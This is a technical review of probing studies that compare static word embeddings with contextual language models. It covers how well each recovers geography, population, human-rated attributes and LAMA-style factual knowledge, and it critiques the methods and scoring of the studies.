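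In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) predicted many attributes of countries and cities, including their coordinates. They took 1,000-dimensional Word2Vec vectors for 260 countries and 1,645 cities, and trained a separate logistic regression for each attribute in the knowledge base Freebase that enough of the places had. For countries, they used 707 numeric attributes and 247 yes-or-no ones. They tested the predictions on countries and cities left out of training.

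For numeric attributes, they scored each prediction by its rank. If a country is fifth in the true order and its predicted value would put it ninth, the gap is the three countries in between. The score is the median gap divided by the length of the list, so 0.1 means about four places in a list of forty.

| Attribute of countries | Word2Vec | Always predicting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | 0.07 | 0.30 |
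| GDP per person | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Fertility rate | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Total GDP | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Population | 0.25 | 0.42 |

Every row beats its baseline, but that baseline is the mean, which is a poor guess for an attribute like population because a few very large countries pull it far above the typical value. Always guessing the middle of the ranked list would be better. Half of all countries rank within a quarter of the list's length of the middle, so this guess scores about 0.25 on any attribute. By that standard, Word2Vec did very well on location and GDP per person, slightly better than the middle guess on total GDP, and no better on population.

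Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to what people write about. Luxembourg appears near words like "rich" and "broadband" more often than India does, while a large total GDP may only mean that a country is big. Their method also made population harder to predict than necessary. They rescaled the raw figures to run from 0 to 1 without first taking logarithms, which would have spread the countries out. Most countries therefore fell in a narrow band near zero, where small errors change the ranking a lot.

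Counting how often a city's name appears is a much simpler way to estimate its population. In Louwerse and Zwaan's newspapers, these counts correlated with population at 0.85, 0.84 and 0.61, compared with 0.51 for the students' estimates. But PMI divides out this frequency information, so vectors trained on a text can be uninformative about population even when the text itself is very informative.

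A regression probe recovered the distances between cities better than the raw vectors did. The similarity of two cities' Word2Vec vectors correlated with their physical distance at −0.45, while the distance between the positions the regression predicted correlated with the true distance at 0.88. The remaining errors had a cultural pattern. For example, the regression placed Nauru and French Polynesia in the Indian Ocean, near the better-known islands of Mauritius and the Seychelles.

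### Size, danger and other human ratings

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, used no training examples. To rank animals by size, they subtracted each of the GloVe vectors for "small", "little" and "tiny" from each of those for "large", "big" and "huge", averaged the nine differences, and measured how far each animal's vector extends along the average. They compared the results with ratings from 25 people per test, for 52 combinations of a category and a feature.

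The median correlation with the ratings was 0.47. The highest was 0.94, for first names rated by gender. Correlations for danger were 0.71 for cities and 0.60 for animals, and those for US states were 0.57 for temperature and 0.52 for wealth. The method failed to predict ratings of how large cities are (0.14) or how expensive they are (−0.16). Disagreement among the raters explains little of this, since the ratings from two halves of a group typically correlated at 0.94.

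Animals scored 0.67 for size but only 0.07 for weight. Big animals are generally heavy, so the size direction should also rank them fairly well by weight. This means the vectors contained information about weight that the weight direction did not capture, presumably because words like "heavy" and "light" have so many other uses. Using only one end of a scale gave even worse results, with a median correlation of 0.06 across all 52 tests. A low score from this method is therefore weak evidence that an attribute is absent from the vectors. A high score is more convincing because the method was not fitted to the ratings and so could not overfit them, but it shows agreement with what people believe, which may differ from the facts.

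Utsumi (2018), in *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models*, looked for gaps more systematically, using existing ratings of 535 words on 65 attributes. The attributes were chosen to match functions of the human brain and ranged from colour and pain to communication and fear. Utsumi trained vectors with three methods on two collections of text, then predicted each word's ratings from a mapping fitted to the other 534 words. The best predictions came from skip-gram vectors with a small neural network and had an average correlation of 0.63 with the actual ratings. A linear mapping from the same vectors reached 0.60.

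Social, cognitive and causal attributes were generally the easiest, with correlations above 0.7. Sensory, motor, spatial and temporal attributes were generally harder, except for shape, texture and sound. Emotional attributes were also harder than social and cognitive ones, which surprised Utsumi, given how well programs detect positive and negative opinions in text. The order was much the same for all the vectors.

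Utsumi's poor results for space need not contradict the maps, because the ratings usually measure how important an attribute is to a word's meaning, not its value. A high rating for colour shows that colour matters for the concept, but not which colour it is. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether vectors can locate a city or put two events in order.

### One hundred cities

The first version of Barenholtz's paper, from March 2026, used ridge probes to predict the latitude, longitude and average temperature of 100 cities from GloVe and Word2Vec vectors, both with 300 numbers per word. About 80 cities were used for training and 20 for testing. R² for GloVe and Word2Vec, respectively, was 0.71 and 0.66 for latitude, 0.78 and 0.87 for longitude, and 0.47 and 0.62 for temperature. Over ten splits, the averages were 0.74 for latitude, 0.75 for longitude and 0.58 for temperature,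 so the results did not depend on a lucky choice of test cities.

A second test predicted year of birth from the surnames of 194 historical figures, ranging from Homer to Stephen Hawking. R² was about 0.5, with an average error of around 350 years. The predictions were accurate enough to separate antiquity from modern times, but not much more.

To find the words behind the temperature result, Barenholtz also compared the GloVe vectors of some 17,000 common words with each city's vector, then correlated each word's similarities with the cities' temperatures. "Dengue" (0.62) and "coconut" (0.61) were associated with warm cities, and "chemist" (−0.67) and "violinist" (−0.59) with cold ones. With that many words and only 86 cities, the strongest correlation expected by chance is about 0.4, so these correlations are probably real. But a word like "violinist" has little to do with weather, and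 the words seem to separate Europe from the tropics as much as cold cities from warm ones.

Each city's similarity to "cold" minus its similarity to "warm" also predicted temperature surprisingly well. The correlation was −0.79, which corresponds to 62% of the variance, about as much as the probe explained with its 300 fitted weights.

To find out which parts of the vectors the probe relied on, Barenholtz removed them. For country names, this meant finding up to 20 directions that account for most of the variation among 68 country vectors, subtracting each city's component along those directions, and fitting the probe again. The other vocabularies went the same way. The GloVe scores were:

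| Removed from the city vectors | Latitude | Longitude | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Country names | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Climate and weather words | 0.64 | 0.81 | −0.17 |
| All six vocabularies tested | 0.27 | 0.70 | −0.83 |

Removing all six took away 105 of the 300 dimensions. Removing 105 random dimensions lowered R² for latitude by only 0.05, so the loss came from these particular directions. Much of the probe's success with latitude seems to depend on directions that distinguish countries. This fits the suspicion that probes often infer latitude from the country, but doesn't prove it, because country vectors also differ by climate and continent.

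Longitude could still be read from the vectors after almost every intervention. Barenholtz suggests that it comes from city names occurring near each other. *Reconstructing Maps from Text* gives this some independent support, because it controlled which words occurred together and found that standard models could reproduce a map only if the city names themselves co-occurred. For the months of the year, deleting direct co-occurrences between the month names had made hardly any difference, perhaps because far more words vary with the season than with longitude.

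The numbers in the table are less precise than they look. Removing all six vocabularies hurt longitude predictions less than removing country names alone, which can happen by chance with only 20 test cities.

### Testing the failures

The same probes failed to predict GDP per person (R² of −2.58 with GloVe and −0.97 with Word2Vec), population (−2.96 and −1.77) and elevation (−0.02 and 0.14). Barenholtz treats these failures as negative controls, evidence that a probe cannot extract just any fact about the world from word vectors.

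But scores this low suggest a bad fit. A probe that finds no signal should score near 0 if its ridge penalty is large enough. Either the penalty was too small or the 20 test cities were unusual. The ten-split check could have distinguished these explanations, but the paper reports it only for latitude, longitude and temperature.

The sample was also very small, with only 80 cities to fit 300 weights, and a penalty strong enough to prevent overfitting may also suppress a weak signal. This makes the successes on latitude and longitude impressive, but a failure could easily be due to the small sample or the penalty. Barenholtz concedes that the attributes may be present but not recoverable with this sample size and type of probe. The paper's later version drops the analysis.

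For GDP per person, the other evidence clearly suggests a false negative. Gupta and colleagues predicted it almost as well as they predicted countries' locations, and Grand and colleagues got a correlation of 0.52 for the wealth of US states without any training. A vector that reveals a city's country should also reveal much of the city's income level. The main contrary result is the correlation of −0.16 for expensive cities, which comes from the same method that failed on the weight of animals.

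No study here has read population convincingly from the vectors themselves. Word2Vec's score for countries was no better than guessing the middle of the list, and the projection for city size reached only 0.14. All three tests had weaknesses, so these results don't show that the information is missing. Only one small test covers elevation.

### What the vectors carry

Static vectors encode location well, at least to the right part of a continent. They also encode wealth per person, gender, danger, and social and cognitive qualities, all of which shape how people write about something. They encode historical era only coarsely.

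Many other attributes can be predicted from word vectors because they correlate with location. Gupta and colleagues predicted international calling codes with a score of 0.12 (lower is better), nearly as well as they predicted GDP per person. Codes that begin with 2 are mostly African and those that begin with 3 or 4 are European, so a rough location is enough. Numeric ISO codes, which roughly follow the alphabetical order of country names, scored 0.26, worse than predicting the mean. Location also partly explains the results for temperature and for the age of cities. Barenholtz's probes predicted city age with an R² of about 0.26, plausibly because European cities tend to be older.

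Arbitrary labels are the clearest example of information the vectors do not encode. Many sensory and bodily attributes are also recovered relatively poorly, at least when measured by how much they matter to a word's meaning. It is unclear whether the vectors encode population, total GDP or elevation. Testing this would require thousands of places, logarithms for the skewed quantities, and a comparison with the average for each place's country, since a good score might otherwise reflect little more than the country.

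## Factual questions: nearest neighbours against BERT

The studies so far tested static vectors on their own, which doesn't show what a language model adds. *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?* (Dufter, Kassner and Schütze, 2021) compared fastText and BERT on the same set of about 34,000 factual questions, such as which country Paris is the capital of. fastText could only pick the possible answer whose vector was closest to the vector for the question's subject, here "Paris", but it scored slightly higher than BERT.

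### The LAMA test

The questions come from LAMA, a test introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019). BERT learns by predicting hidden words, so LAMA presents each fact as a sentence with a blank, such as "Paris is the capital of …". By the paper's definition, a model knows a fact if it fills the blank correctly. The part of LAMA that most later studies use covers 41 relations from the database Wikidata, such as "capital of" and "native language". Each relation has one hand-written sentence template and at most 1,000 facts. The score is the percentage of correct first answers, averaged over the relations.

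BERT-large, the bigger of the two original versions, scored 32.3%. Always giving each relation's most common answer scored 22.0%. A conventional program for extracting facts from text scored only slightly higher than BERT, at 33.8%, even though Petroni and colleagues gave it sentences that state the facts and helped it match the names. BERT got no such help and no training on the questions. Petroni and colleagues concluded that language models "might become a viable alternative" to databases extracted from text, and others also took the scores as evidence that BERT stores facts.

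Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might only have learned which words tend to occur together. One of their results gave some support to this, since BERT-large was more often right when the static word vectors of the subject and the answer were similar (a correlation of 0.31).

### Names that give the answer away

LAMA also contains many facts that are easy to guess. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) gives the example of two French actors. BERT correctly predicts that Jean Marais's native language is French, but it predicts Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, whose name sounds Italian.

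They removed such facts in two steps. First they deleted every fact whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as Apple making the Apple Watch. This removed 12% of all facts and 81% of those about manufacturers. Then, for facts about people's languages, nationalities and places of birth or death, they prompted BERT to predict where each part of the person's name is common. If the right answer was among the top three predictions, they deleted the fact. The remaining hard-to-guess facts make up LAMA-UHN, short for "unhelpful names".

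On a slightly larger version of LAMA, the smaller BERT-base's score fell from 29.2% to 20.2% after this filtering. Poerner and colleagues then replaced the name in each question with the subject's entity vector from Wikipedia2Vec, using a linear map to convert it into the form of BERT's input embeddings. This version scored 29.1% on all facts and 28.2% on the hard-to-guess ones. The static vector supplied information about the subject that BERT could not get from the name, but BERT still had to work out which of that information the question asked for.

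### Typed queries

Answering a LAMA question involves two tasks, which Dufter and colleagues call typing and ranking. Typing means recognising that the answer to "Paris is the capital of …" should be a country or region, and ranking means choosing the right one. To test only ranking, they gave both methods a list of candidates for each relation, consisting of every answer that occurs for it in the data. The lists averaged 151 candidates.

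For BERT-base, they put each candidate in the blank and chose the one to which BERT gave the highest probability. For fastText, they chose the candidate c whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the vector of the subject q:

cos(q, c) = q·c / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on their directions. The researchers split the text of Wikipedia into words and word pieces from a vocabulary of a chosen size, then trained fastText vectors of 300 numbers each on it. A name missing from the vocabulary gets the average of its pieces' vectors.

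Take the question "Florence is the capital of …", and suppose that vectors have only two numbers:

| | Invented vector | Cosine similarity to "Florence" |
|---|---|---|
| "Florence" | (3, 4) | |
| "Tuscany" | (4, 3) | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| "Italy" | (4, 0) | 12/20 = 0.60 |
| "Queensland" | (−4, 3) | 0/25 = 0 |

The rule correctly picks Tuscany. With its real vectors, fastText also picked Tuscany, while BERT picked Italy. For Canberra, fastText picked Queensland, while BERT correctly picked Australia. Nothing in the calculation refers to capitals, so if the candidates were painters, the rule would return the painter whose vector is closest to "Florence".

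### The scores

| Method | Vocabulary | All facts | Hard-to-guess facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer | | 22.0% | 23.7% |
| BERT-base | 30,000 | 39.6% | 30.7% |
| fastText | 30,000 | 16.4% | 5.8% |
| fastText | 120,000 | 34.3% | 25.0% |
| fastText | 250,000 | 37.7% | 29.0% |
| fastText | 500,000 | 39.9% | 31.8% |
| fastText | 1,000,000 | 41.2% | 33.4% |

With a million entries, fastText beat BERT by 1.6 points on all facts and by 2.7 points on the hard-to-guess ones. It also had the right answer among its top five slightly more often (66.8% against 64.1%).

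The score depends heavily on vocabulary size. With 30,000 entries, fastText did worse than always giving the most common answer. Most names are then split into several pieces, and the average of those pieces represents the named thing poorly. Many of the few correct answers probably came from pieces shared by the subject and the answer, since the score fell to 5.8% once the filter had removed the most helpful names. When Dufter and colleagues used BERT's own vocabulary, which is about the same size, fastText reached 26.9%, probably because LAMA was designed around answers that are single tokens for BERT, so this vocabulary keeps most answers whole.

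For English, I would call the result a tie. The 1.6-point lead is small and comes from the best of several vocabulary sizes. BERT's score also depends on the wording of the single sentence used to test each relation. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) found that BERT-base's accuracy on capitals dropped by about 80% when "The capital of X is Y" was replaced with a sentence about the seat of government. The wider lead on hard-to-guess facts is not quite fair to BERT either, because Poerner and colleagues used BERT's own guesses to decide which facts about people to delete.

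The other nine languages show a clearer difference. Here Dufter and colleagues compared fastText with multilingual BERT, a single model that covers many languages:

| Language | Commonest answer | Multilingual BERT | fastText, largest vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 21.9% | 17.2% | 31.7% |
| Finnish | 21.3% | 20.6% | 30.9% |
| German | 22.3% | 31.5% | 32.5% |
| Hebrew | 22.9% | 17.5% | 33.7% |
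| Japanese | 21.3% | 15.1% | 27.0% |
| Korean | 21.7% | 18.9% | 31.5% |
| Spanish | 21.6% | 33.6% | 36.6% |
| Thai | 23.7% | 13.5% | 31.8% |
| Turkish | 23.5% | 33.8% | 36.1% |

In six of the nine languages, multilingual BERT did worse than always giving the most common answer. But fastText had separate vectors and a separate vocabulary for each language. Multilingual BERT shares one vocabulary of 110,000 entries across all its languages, so a BERT trained only on Thai might do much better.

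Training the English fastText vectors took about 5 kilowatt-hours of electricity, 0.3% of the estimated 1,507 for BERT. However, fastText is the larger model, with 300 million parameters (a million vectors of 300 numbers each) compared with BERT's 110 million. Part of its success comes from having room for a separate vector for each of many names.

### Different mistakes

The two methods reach similar scores but give quite different answers. BERT tends to repeat a few common ones. On average, it used 85 of the 151 candidates, and fastText used 119. For music genres, BERT mostly answered "jazz", even for Giulio Caccini, a composer of early operas. Common answers also account for more of BERT's score. When Dufter and colleagues left out every fact whose answer is the most common one for its relation, BERT's score fell from 39.6% to 35.7%, while fastText's rose from 41.2% to 42.5%.

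fastText's mistakes are usually close associates of the subject. It named Gothic as the language of the story *The Vampyre* and Hebrew as the original language of *The God Delusion*. It also confused places with people, answering that Rob Lee was born in Gary and that James Northcote died in Morris.

fastText made some mistakes that were easy to avoid, such as predicting that Ukraine borders Ukraine and that Vienna is twinned with Vienna. Every word is its own nearest neighbour, and the rule did not exclude the subject from the candidates, although excluding it could only have raised the score.

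### Why the relation is hardly needed

The candidate list already contains most of the information about the relation. Suppose the vector for "Florence" is the sum of perpendicular unit vectors for the things associated with it, such as Tuscany, the Italian language and the Renaissance. Its dot product with each of these vectors is then 1, and its dot product with the vectors for unrelated words is 0. The closest match to the same vector is therefore Tuscany in a list of regions and Italian in a list of languages.

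Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) proved in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* that a small language model can store facts in much this way. In their construction, a subject's input embedding contains the answers for all its relations, and a small network selects the one that answers the question. The embedding's length needs to grow only in proportion to the number of relations times the logarithm of the number of subjects. In experiments on made-up facts, they froze this network and gave the subjects suitable new embeddings, and the model then answered questions about entirely new facts. The network had therefore learned to select answers from the embeddings, where the facts were stored.

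In that model, every relation has the same possible answers, so a list of candidates would not help and the selecting network is essential. Most of LAMA's relations differ in the kind of answer they take, so in a typed query the list does the selecting instead. The theory describes trained language models rather than fastText, but it helps explain how one fixed vector per subject can be used to answer so many different questions.

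The nearest-neighbour rule can't distinguish between two relations that have the same candidates. Dante, for example, was born in Florence and died in Ravenna, but given the same list of cities, the rule returns the same city for both questions. It can therefore answer both correctly only for people who died where they were born. It also can't distinguish "X owns Y" from "Y owns X", because cosine similarity is the same in both directions. BERT receives a different sentence for each relation, so it can in principle give different answers.

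A good score on typed LAMA questions therefore shows that a method associates the right things with each other, but not that it represents how they are related. Pairs of questions like the two about Dante would test that much better.

Dufter and colleagues go further and suggest that BERT may answer these questions by something like a nearest-neighbour search among words of the right type. One of their own experiments makes this less convincing. They gave BERT each name without a sentence, averaged its activations at each layer, and applied the nearest-neighbour rule to the resulting static vectors. At every layer, the scores were far below those BERT reached with full sentences, and the first two layers did best. If BERT relied on a simple search among such vectors, the scores should have been higher. This is only weak evidence, though, because BERT isn't trained on isolated names, and averaging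 may discard information about them. Dufter and colleagues point out that names taken from real sentences might give better vectors.

### What the comparison leaves out

BERT can work out what type of answer a question needs without a candidate list. *Prompt Tuning or Fine-Tuning* (Fichtel, Kalo and Balke, 2021) reports that BERT-base, with no list, scores 31.1% on all facts and 21.8% on the hard-to-guess ones. Adding the list thus raises BERT's score by about nine points. fastText could hardly answer without one, since the nearest word to "Florence" in the whole vocabulary could just as easily be another Italian city.

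Typing also helps much larger models. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (El Hamdani, Haffoudhi et al., 2025) tested Llama-3.1-70B on general-knowledge questions. It measured F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it gives. The model's F1 was 32.3% when it could answer freely, 35.8% when it had to choose from 3.6 million valid names, and 46.0% when the list contained only answers that occur for the relation in question. Restricting the model to valid names mostly removes problems with spelling and phrasing, so the further gain of ten points is a better estimate of how much typing helps.

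fastText also does worse on long names. When both methods used the same vocabulary, fastText's score fell as the subject's name was split into more pieces, while BERT's stayed about the same. fastText only averages the pieces, while BERT combines them through attention. This lets BERT work with a vocabulary of only 30,000 entries and handle names that have no trained vector of their own.

A little further training can also improve BERT. Fichtel and colleagues trained it on up to 1,000 facts per relation and raised its score to 48.4% on all facts and 39.1% on the hard-to-guess ones, without a candidate list. Both scores are higher than fastText's. Some of the gain probably comes from learning which answers are common, because a model that starts from random weights can reach 21% after the same kind of training. A fair comparison would also train a probe on the fastText vectors with the same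 facts.

### Tests with fewer guessable answers

Researchers later tried to remove the shortcuts in LAMA. *KAMEL* (Kalo and Fichtel, 2022) covers 234 relations, allows answers of any length, and drops facts whose answer appears in the subject's name. OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, had an F1 of 52.9% on LAMA but only 17.6% on KAMEL. Even on the relations the two tests share, it reached only 24.0% on KAMEL. But many answers remained easy to guess, and always giving the most common one scored 9.7%. OPT scored highest on animal breed, at 93%, because most of the animals are racehorses and nearly all of those are Thoroughbreds.

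Wiland and colleagues point out that "Antarctica" is the right answer to 72% of LAMA's questions about continents. In their benchmark, BEAR, every answer to a relation is correct equally often, so repeating a common answer doesn't help. They also removed names that give away the answer and chose better-known subjects. Each candidate answer gets its own sentence, and the model picks the most probable one, so these are typed queries too. Random guessing scores 4.7%.

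*Time Course MechInterp* (2025) uses a set of facts that also leaves out questions like which city the Leaning Tower of Pisa is in. *PROOF* (Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues, 2026) has 18,486 questions, including 1,849 for which none of the listed answers is correct. A nearest-neighbour rule would get all 1,849 wrong, because some candidate is always nearest, unless it also required a minimum similarity before answering. *PROOF* also tests some facts in both directions, and models usually do better at naming the object of a relation than its subject. The 18 open models tested scored between 6.6% and 57.6%, where chance is 8.6%.

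Newer models are far ahead of BERT on these tests. On BEAR, BERT-base scored 18.4% and Llama-2-13B 66.9%. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) repeated the test with more models and slightly different sentences. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.2% and Qwen3.5-9B 51.0%. ModernBERT-large, a recent model of the same type as BERT and about three times the size of BERT-base, scored only 22.0%, so newer training methods alone don't explain the progress. Within each model family, larger models generally did better.

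Neither KAMEL nor BEAR includes a static baseline, although the nearest-neighbour rule would work unchanged on BEAR's candidate lists. We therefore don't know how much of Llama's score could be explained by word associations. But fastText would need more than 60% on BEAR to match Llama, and it reached only 41.2% on LAMA, where the answers are much easier to guess. It is very unlikely to tie with these larger models as it did with BERT.

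## Cities and household objects: Word2Vec against BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2

Dufter and colleagues compared fastText and BERT without training a probe on either. Two studies of spatial knowledge did train probes, on both static and contextual vectors. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard) examines the positions of cities and countries. *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?* (Henlein and Mehler, 2022) examines which room an object belongs in, what its parts are and which objects people use for an action. Static vectors did better in some of these comparisons and worse in others, and the result often depended on the type of probe or how it was scored.

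### Placing cities and countries

Liétard and colleagues compared Word2Vec with GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, a model built like BERT but trained on more text, using 249 countries and territories and 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants. To give the contextual models context, they put each name into three simple sentences: "He lives in X", "She moved to X" and "I come from X". They averaged the activations of the last four layers, and averaged over tokens when a name had several. The sentences contain no information about the place, so they don't show which city is meant when several share a name.

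The researchers trained two probes on 80% of the places and tested them on the rest. The linear probe was a lasso, which resembles ridge regression but penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, so many weights become exactly zero. The other was a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units. The table gives the mean distance between predicted and true positions.

| | Cities, neural probe | Cities, linear probe | Countries, neural probe | Countries, linear probe |
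|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 2,612 km | 3,447 km | 3,738 km | 4,379 km |
| BERT-base | 4,195 km | 3,780 km | 4,950 km | 4,944 km |
| BERT-large | 3,315 km | 3,077 km | 3,603 km | 4,488 km |
| RoBERTa-base | 4,278 km | 4,148 km | 5,522 km | 5,036 km |
| RoBERTa-large | 3,876 km | 3,686 km | 4,764 km | 4,433 km |
| GPT-2 | 4,613 km | 4,498 km | 5,111 km | 5,658 km |

With the neural probe, Word2Vec placed cities about 700 km closer to their true positions than BERT-large did. With the linear probe, BERT-large was 370 km closer. For countries, BERT-large was most accurate with the neural probe, by 135 km, and Word2Vec was most accurate with the linear probe, by 54 km over RoBERTa-large. These margins are small enough that, with 249 countries, they could easily be due to chance.

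The neural probe placed cities better than the linear probe did for Word2Vec, but worse for all five contextual models. Overfitting is a likely reason. The network's first layer has 100 weights for every number in the vector, which makes 30,000 for Word2Vec and 102,400 for BERT-large, and there were only about 2,800 training cities.

The linear probe may have put Word2Vec at a disadvantage. Its penalty setting was fixed at 0.5 for coordinates and 1 for the other tasks, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark tuned theirs. A fixed setting penalizes the probe more when the vectors contain smaller numbers. If every number in a vector is ten times smaller, the probe needs weights ten times larger to make the same predictions, and the penalty is ten times higher. Word2Vec's numbers tend to be smaller than BERT's, and the paper does not mention rescaling them.

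### Probe error reduction

Liétard and colleagues rank the models by a different score, which compares each probe with a control task. They averaged the control errors over ten random shuffles of the labels. Probe error reduction is then

1 − (error on the real task) / (error on the control task)

For Word2Vec with the neural probe, the error for cities is 2,612 km on the real task and 7,825 km on the control task, so the reduction is 1 − 2,612/7,825 = 0.67. A reduction of 1 would mean perfect predictions, and 0 would mean no improvement over shuffled labels.

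Overfitting can make a probe look better on this score. With shuffled labels there is nothing to learn, so a probe does best by predicting roughly the same central point for every place. A probe that fits accidents of the training set has a larger error. A high control error is therefore a sign of overfitting, but it improves the score because the real error is divided by it. Suppose two probes both have a real error of 4,000 km, with control errors of 7,000 km and 8,000 km. Their predictions on the real labels are equally good, but the first scores 0.43 and the second 0.50.

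Ranking the models by error reduction instead of real error changes the order for countries. With the linear probe, Word2Vec has the lowest real error (4,379 km) but also an unusually low control error (7,234 km, compared with 8,394 km for BERT-large). Its error reduction is therefore 0.40, behind BERT-large at 0.47 and RoBERTa-large at 0.45. Differences in control error also affect the comparison between probes. All five contextual models placed cities less accurately with the neural probe than with the linear one, but their error reduction was higher because their control errors rose from about 7,000 km to about 8,000 km.

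The control task is still useful for checking that a probe has learned something real, and every coordinate probe passes it. The error in kilometres is the better guide to which vectors locate places best.

### Population and borders

The two scores disagree even more about the populations of countries. Here the error is the mean squared error, with population in millions.

| | Linear: error | Linear: reduction | Neural: error | Neural: reduction |
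|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 22,112 | −0.24 | 12,142 | 0.62 |
| BERT-base | 26,583 | 0.12 | 16,382 | 0.59 |
| BERT-large | 22,559 | 0.28 | 17,166 | 0.63 |
| RoBERTa-base | 26,375 | 0.08 | 15,266 | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa-large | 22,927 | 0.12 | 16,390 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2 | 32,130 | 0.37 | 15,264 | 0.57 |

Word2Vec has the lowest error with both probes. GPT-2 has both the highest error and the best error reduction with the linear probe, as does BERT-large with the neural probe. Word2Vec's negative score means its linear probe did worse on the real populations than on shuffled ones.

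These numbers are a poor measure of how well the probes predict population in general, because squared errors give enormous weight to China and India. A probe that predicted the average for both would be about 1.35 billion people short on each, and those two errors alone would add almost 15,000 to the mean squared error over 249 countries. As in Gupta and colleagues' test, taking logarithms first would have helped.

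For city populations, the paper reports only the error reduction. Word2Vec comes first with the linear probe (0.63, against 0.55 for BERT-large) and last with the neural probe (0.51, against 0.62 to 0.71 for the others). For city positions, the neural probe favoured Word2Vec, so neither type of probe consistently suits static vectors. Still, the linear result comes from about 700 test cities, which makes it better evidence that static vectors carry some information about population than the earlier tests on them. It is hard to judge how good the predictions are without the raw errors.

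In the last task, a neural probe received the vectors of two countries and predicted whether they share a border. Word2Vec was right for 84.9% of pairs, BERT-large for 87.3% and GPT-2, the worst, for 80.8%. Accuracy on the control task was about 50%. Liétard and colleagues conclude that predicting such local relations is too easy a task to distinguish the models. If they drew the pairs without a border at random, most of those pairs would consist of countries on different continents, and a probe that recognised only continents would do well.

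### Two readings of the results

In their abstract, Liétard and colleagues emphasise that larger models did best. BERT-large and RoBERTa-large placed both cities and countries better than their base versions with either probe, and they take this as a sign that text contains more geographic information than the smaller models extract. The abstract doesn't mention Word2Vec, but in the discussion they conclude that contextual models "do not show significantly better performances than Word2Vec".

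The two readings are compatible because the first compares models of the same family with each other, and the second compares all of them with a static baseline. Like fastText in the comparison on LAMA, Word2Vec has more parameters than the models it is compared with. It stores 300 numbers for each of three million words and phrases, or 900 million in total, nearly three times as many as BERT-large.

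Gurnee and Tegmark call the study by Liétard and colleagues the most similar to their own. They suggest that it found only "limited" geographic information because its largest model had 345 million parameters, which they describe as 500 times fewer than Llama-2-70B. The correct ratio is about 200. They also write that earlier studies "only consider a few hundred well known cities". Barenholtz takes this as a criticism of Liétard and colleagues, but it refers to older work on word counts and embeddings. Liétard and colleagues used 3,527 cities, so the description would not fit their study. It is not quite right about the older work either, since Gupta and colleagues used 1,645.

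Model size could plausibly explain the limited accuracy. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, probed BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and several larger models on the places that Gurnee and Tegmark had collected. R² rose consistently with model size. BERT-large again did well for its size, matching a version of Pythia with three times as many parameters.

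Larger models also have longer activations, which give a probe more numbers to use. To test whether this explained the trend, Godey and colleagues lengthened each activation by appending a copy of it, and the scores fell slightly. But a copy gives a linear probe no new information, so this test does little to show how a thousand extra distinct numbers would affect the scores. Compressing the larger activations to the length of the smaller ones would be a better test.

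Size may explain why these models did poorly, but it doesn't explain why Word2Vec did as well as they did. Gurnee and Tegmark did not run a static baseline on their own data, so their results could not show whether Llama-2 would also fail to beat one. Later tests found that Llama-2 places cities clearly better than static word vectors do.

### Rooms, parts and actions

Henlein and Mehler tested everyday knowledge that people rarely write down. Hardly anyone needs to write that a toothbrush belongs in the bathroom. They collected three small datasets:

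- ten objects for each of five rooms, with the share of each object's recorded appearances that were in that room
- the parts of six objects, such as a bed, a dishwasher and a mortise lock, from an online picture dictionary
- objects that go with six actions, such as eating, reading and wearing, from the how-to website WikiHow

The comparison covered five static embeddings and eight contextual models. Five of the contextual models, including BERT and RoBERTa, learn by filling in masked words. The other three, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, learn by predicting the next word. The contextual models received each word in short sentences such as "This is a toothbrush."

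Some of their measures require no training. The simplest is the cosine similarity between the vectors for two words, such as "toothbrush" and "bathroom". For contextual models, they could also check how much more probable a room becomes when the sentence names the object. They then trained classifiers to predict the room from the object's vector, leaving out one object at a time for testing. The best classifier was usually a neural network with one hidden layer.

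The final score is the distance correlation between the true and predicted associations. It is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly up to scale, and it also detects nonlinear relationships. But it has no sign, so a model could also score well if its predictions were consistently reversed, for example if it associated toothbrushes with every room except the bathroom. The table gives the scores for cosine similarity and for the neural classifier.

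| | Rooms: cosine | Rooms: trained | Parts: cosine | Parts: trained | Actions: cosine | Actions: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| GloVe | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| fastText | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| BERT-base | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| BERT-large | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
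| RoBERTa-large | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| GPT-J | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.69 |

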